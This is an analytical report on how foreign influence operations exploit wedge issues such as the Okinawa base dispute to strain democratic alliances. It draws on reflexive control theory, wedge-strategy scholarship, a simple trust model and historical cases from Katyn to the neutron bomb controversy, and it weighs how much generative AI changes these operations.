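# Automated wedge-issue exploitation and the resilience of democratic alliances

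## What a wedge operation is and how it could weaken an alliance

A wedge operation is an attempt by one state to weaken a rival alliance by inflaming an existing dispute within it. A simple example comes from Okinawa, Japan's southernmost prefecture, which hosts about 70 percent of the US bases in the country. Residents have long complained of aircraft noise, accidents and crime. In late 2024, several thousand Okinawans protested after an American soldier sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reported that they were demanding a complete revision of the agreement that governs US forces in Japan. *China's 'Malinformation' Comes for Okinawa* (Ichihara, 2025) points out that the newspaper omitted that the protesters wanted changes aimed specifically at preventing sexual assaults. The article also barely mentioned the crime, so a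 reader could easily conclude that Okinawans opposed the alliance itself.

The quarrel over the bases is a wedge issue, meaning a real dispute within a society or between allies that an outsider can inflame. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or decisions in another country while hiding who is behind it. The *People's Daily* article is open propaganda, since the newspaper published it under its own name. The nearly 200 X accounts that Nikkei identified in October 2024 fit this definition better. DFRLab's *Japan's technology paradox* (2025) reports that these accounts were inauthentic, meaning that their stated identities were false, and that they amplified misleading videos in favour of Okinawan independence.

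Some researchers define influence operations more broadly. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) includes any deliberate activity by "threat actors" to sway opinion and manipulate decisions, with no mention of concealment. The narrower definition, which requires concealment, is more useful here because governments openly argue their case to foreign publics every day and few people object. In practice, though, open and hidden channels reinforce each other. Niquet (2026) describes a supply chain for claims about Okinawa's status: academic articles provide the historical and legal argument, Chinese media popularise it, and social media accounts share excerpts in a more emotive form.

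Active measures is the older, Soviet term for covert political operations abroad, including forgeries, front groups and planted stories. Such operations threaten alliance cohesion, the willingness of allied governments to keep their commitments and act together. Suzuki, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, judges that information operations about Okinawa and other Japanese controversies appear partly intended to drive a wedge between Japan and its allies. Cohesion concerns governments rather than the public, so an alliance can be unpopular in one province, or even a whole country, while its member governments still honour every commitment. Two bodies of theory, on wedge strategy and on reflexive control, are attempts to explain when outside pressure does change what governments do.

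### The chain from a grievance to an alliance

Seven links connect a complaint about aircraft noise to a weaker alliance. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, affects some of these links much more than others.

| Link | What has to happen | What generative AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Find a grievance | The operator picks a dispute that people already care about | Quick reading of local news and posts in unfamiliar languages |
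| Make messages | Text, images or video sound local | Fluent idiom and large volume at low cost |
| Reach real people | Residents, voters or officials see the material | More believable false identities, but no command over what people read or trust |
| Change or harden opinions | People think differently, or more firmly, than they otherwise would | Long individual conversations that adapt to each person |
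| Create political pressure | People vote, protest, donate or lobby | An imitation of public feeling, such as mass comments |
| Change a government's decision | Ministers do something they would not otherwise have done | No obvious purchase |
| Weaken the alliance | Allies keep fewer commitments or stop acting together | No obvious purchase |

Investigators already treat operations as chains of links. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) divide an operator's conduct into ten links, starting with acquiring assets such as email addresses, and argue that breaking any one of them disrupts at least part of the operation. Their model covers only what investigators can observe and leaves out strategic goals. The same logic applies more strictly to an operation's effects, because each link in that chain depends on the one before. Suppose, for illustration,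 that an operation has an even chance of succeeding at each of the seven links in the chain of effects. It would complete all seven about once in 128 attempts. A tool that guaranteed success at writing messages would improve those odds only to one in 64.

Cheap messages allow more attempts, but repetition helps only when the attempts fail for different reasons. A thousand posts that nobody in Okinawa opens all fail for the same reason. The accounts that Nikkei found drew notable engagement, but their material was mostly written and subtitled in Chinese. A language model could quickly translate it into Japanese, but reaching people in Okinawa would be harder. Bergh (2025), in *Fear of Influence Operations*, reports on interviews with 26 people on Okinawa's main island and on Miyako Island in 2022 and 2023. Social media use was low. People got their news from local papers, television and radio,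 and on Miyako they used YouTube mainly for practical information. Twenty-six interviews cannot represent a whole prefecture, and habits may have changed since, but the finding shows why fluent Japanese alone would not have given the accounts a local audience.

Public opinion was another obstacle. Fishermen on Miyako told Bergh that they resented China because they had lost their fishing grounds in the dispute over the Senkaku Islands. The Strategist's *When China–Japan disputes arise, Beijing plays the Ryukyus card* (2026) cites local polls in which only around 3 percent of residents support full independence, even though the number of Chinese articles pairing "Ryukyu", the islands' old name, with "independence" had grown about twentyfold in a year. Domestic campaigners also struggle to change opinion. *Maps Without Destinations?* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) cites a 2018 review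 of field experiments in US general elections, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect close to zero on people's choice of candidate. A wedge operation might have a larger effect, because views on an obscure treaty are probably easier to change than a choice between two familiar candidates.

Even strong, genuine pressure can fail to change a government's decision. In 1996 Tokyo and Washington agreed to move Futenma, a US Marine air station, to another site, and the current plan would put it at Henoko, also in Okinawa. Xinhua's *Japan ruling bloc-backed Koja wins Okinawa governor race* (2026) reports that Takeshi Onaga, elected governor in 2014, opposed the relocation, as did his successor, Denny Tamaki. In September 2026 Genta Koja, whom Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government backed, beat Tamaki with 59 percent of the vote, according to AsiaOne's *Okinawa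 election win may give Tokyo freer hand on military build-up* (2026). He is the first governor in 12 years to approve of the move, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan's Okinawa ousts anti-US base governor* notes. Twelve years of opposition from elected governors, over a genuine grievance, had not made Tokyo drop the plan. To change the decision, a foreign operator who only amplifies the same grievance would have to achieve more than those governors did.

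A wedge operation can bypass the public entirely by deceiving a minister with a forged document. An operation aimed at the public doesn't need a large reach (the number of real people who see a message) either. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin observe that a marginal story can have an effect if it finds people who are already close to acting. In both cases, the operation still has to lead some government to make a decision it would not otherwise have made.

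### Why a true grievance is harder to counter

A fabricated story can be disproved, but the Okinawan protest did take place, and the protesters did want the agreement changed. A fact-checker who examined the *People's Daily* article would have found the events accurate but the emphasis badly skewed. Ichihara calls this kind of selective truth malinformation and considers it a greater danger in Japan than outright lies. She argues that Japanese internet users tend not to repost obvious disinformation, and that strong public distrust of China protects against claims that people can easily trace to Beijing. Neither safeguard applies when a complaint is true and comes from a neighbour.

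Her evidence that selective truth works better is weaker than her argument for it. She cites the months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when many Japanese media outlets repeated the Russian claim that NATO's expansion had caused the war. But commentators can reach that view without help from Moscow, and Bergh warns against inferring that a foreign message succeeded just because local opinion shares its theme. Researchers have to establish the causal link separately.

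Most people who voice a grievance hold it sincerely, and often held it before any foreign operation took it up. In Japan, Bergh met members of a local peace organisation whose aims matched Beijing's wishes. Its online fundraising had drawn one donation from a body in the United Front, the Chinese Communist Party's network for cultivating sympathisers. The members had formed their opinions in response to local problems, long before China began covert campaigns on social media. Bergh cautions against treating such people as puppets, but accepts that foreign messages could strengthen views they already hold. *Counter FIMI*, from the NATO-accredited strategic communications centre NATO StratCom COE, lists avoiding a binary distinction between foreign and domestic influence among the field's widely accepted principles. The pattern extends well beyond Japan. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations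 are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers, among other things, a covert campaign about data centres and electricity prices, says that foreign operations have long latched onto "existing local issues and sincerely held beliefs".

A clumsy defence can therefore deepen the division an operator is trying to exploit. A resident who objects to a runway, for example, gains a second grievance when told that only a Chinese agent would object. GGR, a research institute at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, analysed posts that falsely portrayed Tamaki as a Chinese agent because he had visited China in 2023 and stressed its historical ties with Okinawa. GGR is concerned that such stories may widen divisions within Okinawa and encourage hate speech against the region.

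### The Breakout Scale

Because the later links are so hard to observe, investigators usually grade operations by how far the material travels. The common yardstick comes from Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
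3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets amplify it.
5. High-profile individuals, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Nimmo designed the scale for people who expose operations and must compare them quickly, without reliable knowledge of what the operator wanted. Every category is based on evidence that others can check. For example, Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the five operations OpenAI disclosed in 2024 as having used its tools rated above a 2. These low ratings show that the material hardly spread.

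The scale measures how far an operation spreads and does not measure persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact "without having to measure changes in behavior". A hoax that newspapers repeat belongs in category four even if readers laugh at it. The scale does not measure audience size either, since several communities on one platform may amount to a few hundred people. Category six needs particular care because it includes both calls for violence, which are part of the message, and policy responses, which are a consequence of it. The response may also not be the one the operator wanted, as when a government tightens its rules against foreign interference.

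Another gap, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, is that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits poorly where wide exposure is unnecessary. The paper's main example, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, is a commercial service that used the company's Claude model to promote clients' political narratives through false personas. Anthropic called for additional measures centred on relationship building and community integration. A persona that spends months winning the trust of one small group might never leave category one, whatever it achieved there.

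### Four meanings of "more effective"

The claim that AI makes influence operations more effective can mean four different things, and the terms researchers use do little to distinguish them. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compared the main ways of assessing disinformation and found that they use terms such as "effect" and "effectiveness" for whatever each means by "impact".

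An operation becomes easier to run when the same output takes less money, time or skill. It becomes wider when more real people see the material, which can fail to happen even if the number of posts or recorded views rises. It becomes more persuasive when the persuasion effect grows, meaning the difference in opinion between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. It becomes more consequential when a government does something it would not have done without the operation.

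The clearest advantage AI offers is lower cost. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) lists resources, the quality of content and the risk of detection as limits on existing campaigns, and a language model could plausibly ease all of them. But lower cost does not necessarily bring the other gains. Bergh expects negligible costs to lead to a great deal of material that nobody engages with, and Langlois-Berthelot and Janin note that extra volume can overload an audience or put it off. Operators' own accounts of success are also a poor guide, since intelligence agencies have inflated the impact of their operations for bureaucratic gain, according to the 2023 study.

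Each meaning requires different evidence. Invoices and output counts can show that an operation became cheaper, and audience data can show that it became wider. Showing persuasion requires an experiment, or at least a fair comparison group. Consequence is the hardest to establish, because it requires judging what a government would have done anyway. Analysts in The Star's *How will the Okinawa governor's race result reshape China's local messaging?* (2026) called Tamaki's defeat a reality check for Beijing. The result is consistent with other signs that Chinese messages won little support in Okinawa, but one election with no comparison cannot show how many votes those messages moved, or in which direction.

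## What the theories of reflexive control and wedge strategy predict

Judging what a government would have done without an operation requires a theory of how governments decide. The two main candidates differ on how much information can achieve by itself. According to the theory of reflexive control, which Soviet researchers developed, a government can get an opponent to choose what it wants by shaping the opponent's picture of the world. Western scholars of alliances focused mostly on rewards and threats in their theory of wedge strategy, and gave propaganda a much smaller role.

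### How reflexive control works

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, coined the term "reflexive control" in 1965, according to de Kievit, a Dutch marine officer who has applied the theory to the war in Ukraine. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, quotes Lefebvre's definition: one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another. The opponent then reaches the decision himself. A basketball feint is a simple example. The attacker leans left, and the defender moves out of the way because he concludes that the attacker is going left.

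The controller begins with a model of how the opponent sees the situation. In a 1995 article for a Russian army journal, Colonel S. Leonenko called this the opponent's filter, meaning the concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true reports from false ones. The controller looks for the weak point in the filter and sends information that will pass through it.

The opponent also models the controller and may expect a trick. Leonenko therefore distinguished degrees of reflex. A side that plans without regard to its opponent has a degree of zero. A side that models its opponent, but assumes the opponent is not modelling it in return, has a degree of one. A side that allows for an opponent at degree one has a degree of two. The side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning.

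Thomas's clearest military example is the Soviet parade of fake intercontinental missiles during the Cold War. Soviet planners knew that foreign attachés attended the parades, one of their few legal chances to gather military information, and would report what they saw in detail. So the army paraded dummies that appeared to carry huge warheads. The planners also expected Western intelligence services to check the reports, and prepared more false evidence for them to find. They wanted the arsenal to look stronger than it was and hoped Western scientists would waste years trying to copy the missiles.

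Colonel S. A. Komov, another Russian military writer, listed eleven mechanisms in 1997:

- Distraction: threaten a vital point, so that the enemy reconsiders his plan.
- Overload: send him a mass of conflicting information.
- Paralysis: make him believe that a vital interest is in danger.
- Exhaustion: draw him into useless operations.
- Deception: get him to move forces to the wrong region before the fighting starts.
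- Division: convince him that he must act against the interests of his coalition.
- Pacification: pass off preparations for an attack as routine training.
- Deterrence: create an impression of overwhelming superiority.
- Provocation: push him into a step that helps you.
- Suggestion: offer information that affects him legally, morally or ideologically.
- Pressure: discredit his government in the eyes of its population.

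Division and pressure come closest to a wedge operation.

### Prediction or hindsight

Reflexive control theory includes so many mechanisms, some of them opposites, that it can be used to explain almost any outcome after the fact. Analysts can call it deception if an opponent moves his troops, paralysis if he freezes, and pacification if he relaxes. Thomas reports that some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as reflexive control by Washington, because the Soviet Union exhausted itself trying to keep up. Some also asked whether the idea of information warfare was another American trick to make Russia waste money.

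Thomas's most dramatic success story has a similar weakness. In October 1993, rebel members of parliament were occupying its building in Moscow. The security services let protesters overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed an imminent assault and the killing of the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and told the crowd to capture the television station, which gave President Boris Yeltsin his grounds for acting against them. Thomas heard the story from a lieutenant in the interior ministry, which had reason to be proud of the operation. The broadcast may have worked as the lieutenant described, but the two men had a huge crowd of supporters outside and might have sent it to the television station anyway.

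Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a better test, because outsiders could observe both the messages and what followed. De Kievit matches Russian actions to nine mechanisms, including one he added to Komov's list, the disruption of computer systems. In the year before the invasion, Russian state media portrayed President Volodymyr Zelensky as a Nazi and a drug addict, and accused his government of planning genocide against Russian speakers. De Kievit interprets this as an attempt to get Ukrainians to welcome Russian troops, especially in the south. The attempt failed, as residents of Kherson and Mykolaiv dug trenches and tracked Russian movements, and the army had so many volunteers that it turned some away for lack of weapons.

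Russia seems to have had more success deceiving Ukraine's commanders. It said its troop build-up was for exercises and kept drawing attention to the eastern Donbas region. When the invasion came, Ukraine's best units were near the Donbas, and Russian troops outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv by twelve to one. Even this result has a simpler explanation, though, because Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years and needed good units there regardless of any Russian deception.

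De Kievit denies that the failures of 2022 refute the theory. He suggests that success in Crimea in 2014 may have made Moscow overconfident, and that Ukrainians had grown more alert to manipulation. This is a fair defence of a technique, since a failed attempt does not prove that the technique never works, but defending a theory requires saying beforehand which attempts will fail.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* argues that reflexive control depends on leanings the target already has. In its account, Western leaders mostly wanted to stay on the sidelines while Moscow dismantled Ukraine, so Moscow was able to persuade them to do so, but it would have failed against leaders determined to stop it. Major General M. D. Ionov, one of the first Soviet officers to take up the theory, held that success is more likely when the controller knows the enemy's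 original plan. Researchers could test both conditions, but the first creates a difficulty, because the more a government already wants to do something, the easier it is to persuade and the less that persuasion explains its decision.

### Russian practice or a Western reading

Commanders manipulated each other's decisions long before Lefebvre. OTH Journal's *Drop Zone Reflexive Control* (2017) gives American examples, such as Nathanael Greene, who split his army during the Revolutionary War to force a choice on the British general Cornwallis. In *Reflexive Control*, Kamphuis treats the theory as a more refined version of *maskirovka*, the Russian tradition of military deception.

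Western analysts have done much to build the reputation of reflexive control. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986) described it as a new method of influence that interested Western Sovietologists. Kolesnyk, who admires Komov's work, complains that some Western researchers treat reflexive control as the whole of information warfare and seem to compete for the most original name for what Russia does.

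Reflexive control appears in Russian military writing, but the evidence that commanders plan by it is weaker. Thomas cites articles by officers in Russian military journals, and a specialist journal that began in 2001, whose editorial council included a member of the state communications agency and the deputy head of the Security Council's information security committee. When Ionov began writing in the 1970s, no Soviet military encyclopaedia listed the term, so he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. For recent practice, de Kievit relies partly on speeches in which two senior officers hinted at the theory, and partly on how closely Russian actions resemble its mechanisms. That resemblance is weak evidence, because the mechanisms include threatening, distracting and tiring out an enemy, which most armies try to do.

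### From one commander to an electorate

The military writers had commanders in mind, and Leonenko wanted to exploit a commander's biography, habits and psychological weaknesses. An electorate has no single biography, and its members have many different filters, so a message that passes through one person's filter may annoy another person into the opposite view. A misled voter is also several steps away from a change of policy, whereas a general who misreads a feint moves a division directly.

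Ionov answered that a controller can assess groups as well as individuals, through traits that people share, such as fear of danger, or through the roles they hold. Komov's pressure mechanism is aimed at a whole population. Defenders can also point out that an operator need not steer everybody. A minister who checks public opinion before deciding what is politically safe is a single decision-maker with a filter, and a false picture of that opinion might get through it. Invented reports of angry voters could then influence the minister more than voters' actual views. This version of the theory is more believable than mass persuasion because it returns to the case the theorists analysed, control of one person's decision. It also yields a distinct prediction, that the effect should appear in what officials believe about voters, even where voters have not changed their minds.

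Reflexive control is harder to use against an alliance than against a single enemy. Ionov warned that a coalition is a far more complex system, and that its stability depends on the situation in each member state. Still, the theory gives propaganda used alone a larger role than most theories do. Selected information can be enough to steer a decision-maker, provided the operator understands him and pushes him in a direction he already leans.

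### Rewards, threats and domestic divisions

Scholars of alliances start from what states want. They call the state that tries to split an alliance the divider, and the member it tries to influence the target. Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies likely to have significant effects use selective accommodation, meaning concessions, compensation and other inducements that detach one potential adversary from the rest. Germany did this in 1939, when it offered Stalin territory in Eastern Europe and avoided a war on two fronts. Britain tried to accommodate Italy in the same period, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side in 1940.

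Crawford expects rewards to work best when the divider's aim is modest, such as neutrality rather than a change of sides, and when they reinforce a position the target already holds. Threats are riskier because they can frighten allies into closer cooperation. CNA (2022), an American defence research organisation, reports that he would ask a divider whether it can outbid its adversary on the issues that matter most to the target, and whether it can deliver the reward alone and reasonably soon.

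In *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013), Izumikawa agrees that dividers usually prefer rewards but rejects the claim that threats generally work less well. He argues that a divider turns to coercion when the target's close alignment with the divider's main enemy poses a grave threat and the divider lacks reward power, the ability to give the target what it wants. His case is US policy towards the Sino-Soviet alliance. In 1953 Washington kept up an economic embargo on China. Beijing asked Moscow for support while the Soviet Union was struggling to meet demand at home, and the friction contributed to their later split. *Accommodation or Coercion* adds that the divider's choice depends partly on the degree of security cooperation between the target and the divider's adversary.

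Crawford's and Izumikawa's theories are not about propaganda, but each implies a prediction about it. On Crawford's account, propaganda alone should achieve little beyond making an existing reluctance more respectable, because a message is not a concession. On Izumikawa's account, propaganda lacks the material harm that gave the embargo its force, and a state that relies on it may have nothing better to offer.

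*Hybrid interference as a wedge strategy* (Wigell, 2019) gives propaganda a larger role. Wigell uses "hybrid interference" to mean mostly covert, non-military ways of dividing a country or coalition, such as clandestine diplomacy, economic leverage and disinformation. The divider exploits the target's domestic disagreements and uses the openness of a liberal democracy as cover. Concealment avoids the drawback that Crawford attributes to threats, because a government that does not notice the pressure has no reason to seek protection from its allies. Propaganda can therefore help to weaken an alliance if it stays hidden and fits a real division, but Wigell presents it as only one of several instruments.

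The evidence so far supports Crawford. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg, 2022) compares nine attempts to divide states, including six recent Chinese and Russian efforts against US alliances. It treats subversion, meaning interference in a target's domestic politics, as a separate kind of wedge. Both clear successes relied on rewards. American diplomacy and money drew Egypt away from the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and Russia divided Turkey from NATO with political support and the sale of an air-defence system. Dividers used subversion against Germany, Greece and Australia, and failed each time. Australia, which also faced Chinese economic coercion, drew closer to the United States and joined it and Britain in the AUKUS security partnership.

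Three failures are a small sample, and the comparison is biased against subversion. Russia stepped up subversion in Germany only after its diplomatic overtures had failed, so it faced a more resistant target. A covert operation that worked and was never exposed would also be missing from any list of cases. The measure of reward power is partly circular. Wallsh and colleagues rate Russia's as low in Germany because Vladimir Putin "ultimately proved unwilling" to give Angela Merkel the settlement in Ukraine that she wanted, which comes close to inferring the cause from the outcome. Greece is the most informative case for this report. Russia used only subversion there, exploiting a live national dispute over whether neighbouring Macedonia should join NATO, and it did not divide Greece from the alliance.

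### A small model of an alliance under strain

A simple calculation shows when a grievance could tip a government's decision. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that an alliance is worth 10 to a government as long as its partner stays in. Membership also carries a domestic cost, *c*, such as protests, lost votes or money spent placating an angry province. If both allies stay, the government gets 10 − *c*. If it stays and the partner leaves, it gets −*c*. If it quits, it gets 4 whatever the partner does. Let *p* be its trust, the probability it gives to the partner staying. The expected value of staying is

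*p*(10 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*) = 10*p* − *c*.

The government stays only if 10*p* − *c* exceeds 4, so its trust must exceed (4 + *c*)/10.

| Domestic cost *c* | Trust must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.0, so even certainty is not enough |

An operation that raises *c* from 2 to 4 raises the trust a government needs to stay in the alliance from 0.6 to 0.8. A government with trust of 0.9 stays in either case, but one with trust of 0.7 would have stayed before and now leaves. Among governments still in an alliance, a grievance therefore matters most where trust is already low.

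Dividers do seem to look for strained alliances. *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024) found that between 1960 and 2010, major powers gave more economic aid to a rival's ally when that ally's political preferences were further from its patron's. The study assumes that such aid is at least partly an attempt to divide, and the correlation does not show that the aid widened any split. If dividers pick alliances that are already in trouble, some later break-ups will be wrongly attributed to wedge operations.

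An operator can also attack trust directly. In the model, a fall of 0.1 in trust does as much damage as one extra point of domestic cost. Wallsh and colleagues recount how Germany tried this in 1905. The Kaiser publicly opposed France's ambitions in Morocco, expecting Britain to stand aside and the French to lose faith in their new partner, but he drove Britain and France closer together.

Grievance in one country can also lower trust in another. Suppose two allies each face a cost of 2 and trust each other at 0.75. An operation raises the cost in one country to 3. Its government now needs trust above 0.7, and its trust is still 0.75, so it stays. Its partner has had no protests of its own, but it sees the protests in the first country, doubts that the alliance will last, and lowers its trust to 0.55. That is below the 0.6 it needs to stay, so it leaves.

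An operation can also backfire in this model. If a government discovers foreign involvement and concludes that it is in greater danger, the alliance becomes more valuable to it. Suppose that the alliance's value rises from 10 to 14 while the domestic cost rises from 2 to 4. The trust needed falls from 0.6 to 8/14, or about 0.57, so the alliance is slightly safer even though the operation has inflamed the grievance. Australia's response to Chinese pressure looks much like this.

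A divider can raise the value of quitting by offering the government a reward, without persuading any voters. If the reward raises that value from 4 to 6, the government needs 0.2 more trust to stay, the same increase that two extra points of grievance would cause.

The model takes *c* as given, although the hardest part of an operation is turning angry posts into a cost that ministers feel. It also allows only two choices, whereas allies can compromise. Under Chinese pressure over an American missile-defence system on its soil, South Korea kept both the system and the alliance but gave Beijing a verbal commitment to limit some future security cooperation. An alliance can also weaken without anyone leaving. The political scientist Scott Wolford argues, in work summarised in the Strauss Center's *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve*, that powerful states soften their threats to keep coalition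 partners.

A partner can also act to save an alliance while trust is falling. In February 2020 the Philippines gave notice that it would end the agreement under which US forces operate in the country. American diplomats had already promised publicly that the two countries' defence treaty covered the South China Sea, and they worked to save the agreement. China kept up its pressure on Philippine interests at sea during the 180-day notice period. Manila suspended the termination in June 2020 and fully restored the agreement in July 2021. Wallsh and colleagues find it puzzling that Beijing did not hold back for a few months, when it had a chance to see an important part of the alliance end.

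### What AI changes in each theory

Reflexive control theory implies that AI helps an operator mainly by improving their model of the audience. A language model can summarise what thousands of residents write about a dispute, using their own expressions, and help the operator guess which arguments they will find convincing. Russia's failure in southern Ukraine shows that a campaign can fail when that guess is wrong. But a campaign aimed at ministers depends on knowing what a cabinet privately intends, and public posts reveal much less about that.

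Leonenko noted in 1995 that computers could help either side. They process information quickly enough to expose a trick, but they lack the intuition that might make a person suspicious. A ministry that used software to summarise letters from the public would face the same problem. The software would become part of the ministry's filter, and an operator could try to distort its summaries with invented letters, even if no voter ever read them.

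Crawford's and Izumikawa's theories imply that AI changes very little. It might help a divider work out which concession a target wants most, but the divider must still be able and willing to provide it. A language model cannot supply Turkey with an air-defence system or lift an embargo. In the worked example, AI does not change the value of quitting, which stays at 4.

Wigell's theory gives automation more scope, because more convincing disguises could keep the target from becoming alarmed for longer. But running many accounts risks exposing the operation sooner, since each additional account gives investigators another chance to find it. If they do, the target may value its alliance more than before.

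## What the archives show about campaigns before generative AI

Historians can check these predictions against older campaigns because some governments have opened their files and some former intelligence officers have described their work. Five campaigns between 1943 and 2019 left enough evidence to compare. In two, an ally broke off relations or dropped a plan, while in the other three the alliance carried on much as before, even though one coincided with some of the largest demonstrations in German history.

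### Katyn, 1943

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers. More than 4,000 of the bodies lay in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk. A year later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Moscow became an ally of the Polish government in exile in London. The Poles kept asking what had happened to their missing officers. In December 1941 Stalin suggested to their prime minister, Władysław Sikorski, that the men might have escaped to Manchuria.

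German forces found the graves at Katyn, and Berlin radio announced the discovery on 13 April 1943. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had foreign journalists, forensic experts and a team from the Polish Red Cross brought to the site. His campaign correctly blamed the Soviet Union, but it also blamed Jews for the killings and claimed more than twice the actual number of dead at Katyn. Germany published these claims under its own name, so the campaign was open propaganda.

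Sikorski's government asked the International Red Cross to investigate. Germany made the same request at almost the same time, which allowed Moscow to accuse the Poles of colluding with Hitler. Stalin broke off relations with the Polish government on 25 April. Goebbels wrote in his diary that enemy broadcasters and newspapers were calling the break a complete victory for German propaganda, and for him personally.

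The timing supports him, but the Polish-Soviet alliance was already failing. Stalin meant to keep the eastern half of Poland, which he had annexed in 1939, and in January 1943 his government had declared its inhabitants Soviet citizens. He was also sponsoring a group of Polish communists who could replace the London government. Historians therefore tend to regard Katyn as Stalin's pretext for the break. The German announcement determined when the break came and let him blame the Poles for it, but he would probably have found another pretext.

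Goebbels had hoped for a larger split, between the Soviet Union and the Western powers, but it did not happen. Churchill pressed the Poles to withdraw their request. His government also kept quiet about a report by its ambassador to the exiles, Owen O'Malley, who thought the Soviets were probably guilty, because Britain needed the Red Army. Sikorski could not set Katyn aside as the British did. He could have ignored the story if the Germans had invented it, but the murders were real, and the victims were Polish officers whose deaths no Polish leader could ignore.

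### The swastika wave, 1959–60

Early on Christmas Day 1959, a student in Cologne found swastikas and the words "Germans demand: Jews out" on a synagogue that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had opened two months earlier. By mid-February, the West German government had counted 833 antisemitic incidents across the country. Similar graffiti had appeared in London, New York, Buenos Aires and Hong Kong.

The wave touched on a real problem, since former Nazis held office in the young republic and open antisemites still had defenders. In *Active Measures*, a history of disinformation, Rid (2020) describes Ludwig Zind, a schoolteacher in Offenburg who boasted to a Jewish businessman in 1957 that he and his men had killed hundreds of Jews. A court sentenced him to a year in prison, but he remained popular in his town. People abroad were easily persuaded that Nazism was returning. Fifty thousand people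 marched on the German embassy in London, and some British companies reportedly dismissed employees for being German.

Adenauer quickly suggested that communists were plotting to discredit West Germany in the eyes of its allies. The *New York Times* reported that nobody had found evidence of such a plot, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German daily, suspected the government of looking for a scapegoat. Rid concludes that Adenauer was right and attributes the campaign to Department D, the disinformation unit that the KGB set up in early 1959 under Ivan Agayants. Its officers wanted to alienate West Germany from Britain, France and the United States and to delay its rearmament. They first tested the method on a Russian village, kicking over gravestones and painting swastikas at night. Most of the villagers were frightened, but a few became active antisemites of their own accord.

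Rid cites several kinds of evidence. West German intelligence reported that the East German party leadership had decided in January 1959 to organise Nazi incidents in the West. Berlin police arrested the leader of a banned neo-Nazi student group, who confessed to working for East German state security for fourteen months. British officials appear to have given the press two intercepted messages from Moscow to East Berlin about the operation. Over the next 35 years, at least seven defectors confirmed a Soviet role. Oleg Kalugin, who served the KGB in New York, wrote that his colleagues paid American agents to paint swastikas on synagogues there and in Washington.

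That is strong evidence that the KGB staged some of the incidents, but much weaker evidence of how many. Rid attributes the first attack, the Cologne graffiti, to the KGB, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. The two young men police arrested belonged to a small right-leaning party. They had visited East Germany twice that year and met Russian civilian staff on a military base, which is suspicious but does not establish that anyone gave them orders. Kalugin replied, "Oh, we did it", when Rid showed him a photograph of the synagogue in 2017, but his own experience was in New York.

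Imitation probably explains much of the wave. A rabbi in New York suspected at the time that news from Cologne had inspired the attacks in his city. East Germany recorded 306 incidents in six weeks, and Moscow had little reason to stage them in a state that claimed to have rooted out Nazism. The village trial also suggests imitation, since a few planted acts there led to others that the KGB did not organise.

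Defectors can also be wrong. In 1957 a bomb in a cigar box killed Henriette Trémeaud in Strasbourg, and leaflets appeared in the name of a German nationalist group that did not exist. A defector from the Stasi, the East German state security ministry, told the CIA that the Stasi had produced the leaflets. The CIA concluded that the Stasi had also planned the bombing, and a senior official told the US Senate so. In 1972 Ladislav Bittman, the former deputy head of disinformation in the Czechoslovak intelligence service, disclosed that his service had been responsible for both. Czech police later identified the operatives.

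Whatever part the KGB played, no ally withdrew a commitment to West Germany. Bonn passed a law against incitement to hatred and kept building up its army within NATO. Yet according to the second intercepted message to East Berlin, the campaign had "considerably strengthened" the Soviet case against full West German rearmament. The wave would reach the top category on Nimmo's Breakout Scale because it prompted a new law, but that law protected Jews and did not weaken the alliance.

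### The neutron bomb, 1977–78

A neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. The US Army wanted it for use against Soviet tanks. Any such battle would have taken place largely in Germany, and many Europeans feared that a weapon with less collateral damage would tempt commanders to use it. Soviet propagandists called it the perfect capitalist weapon, since it killed people and spared property.

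The *Washington Post* revealed the neutron bomb programme in June 1977. In July Egon Bahr, a prominent West German Social Democrat, attacked the bomb in his party's newspaper and put morality above solidarity with the alliance. Nehring and Ziemann (2012), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, trace the first large peace movement of the period to this episode. The opposition therefore included an influential West German from the beginning.

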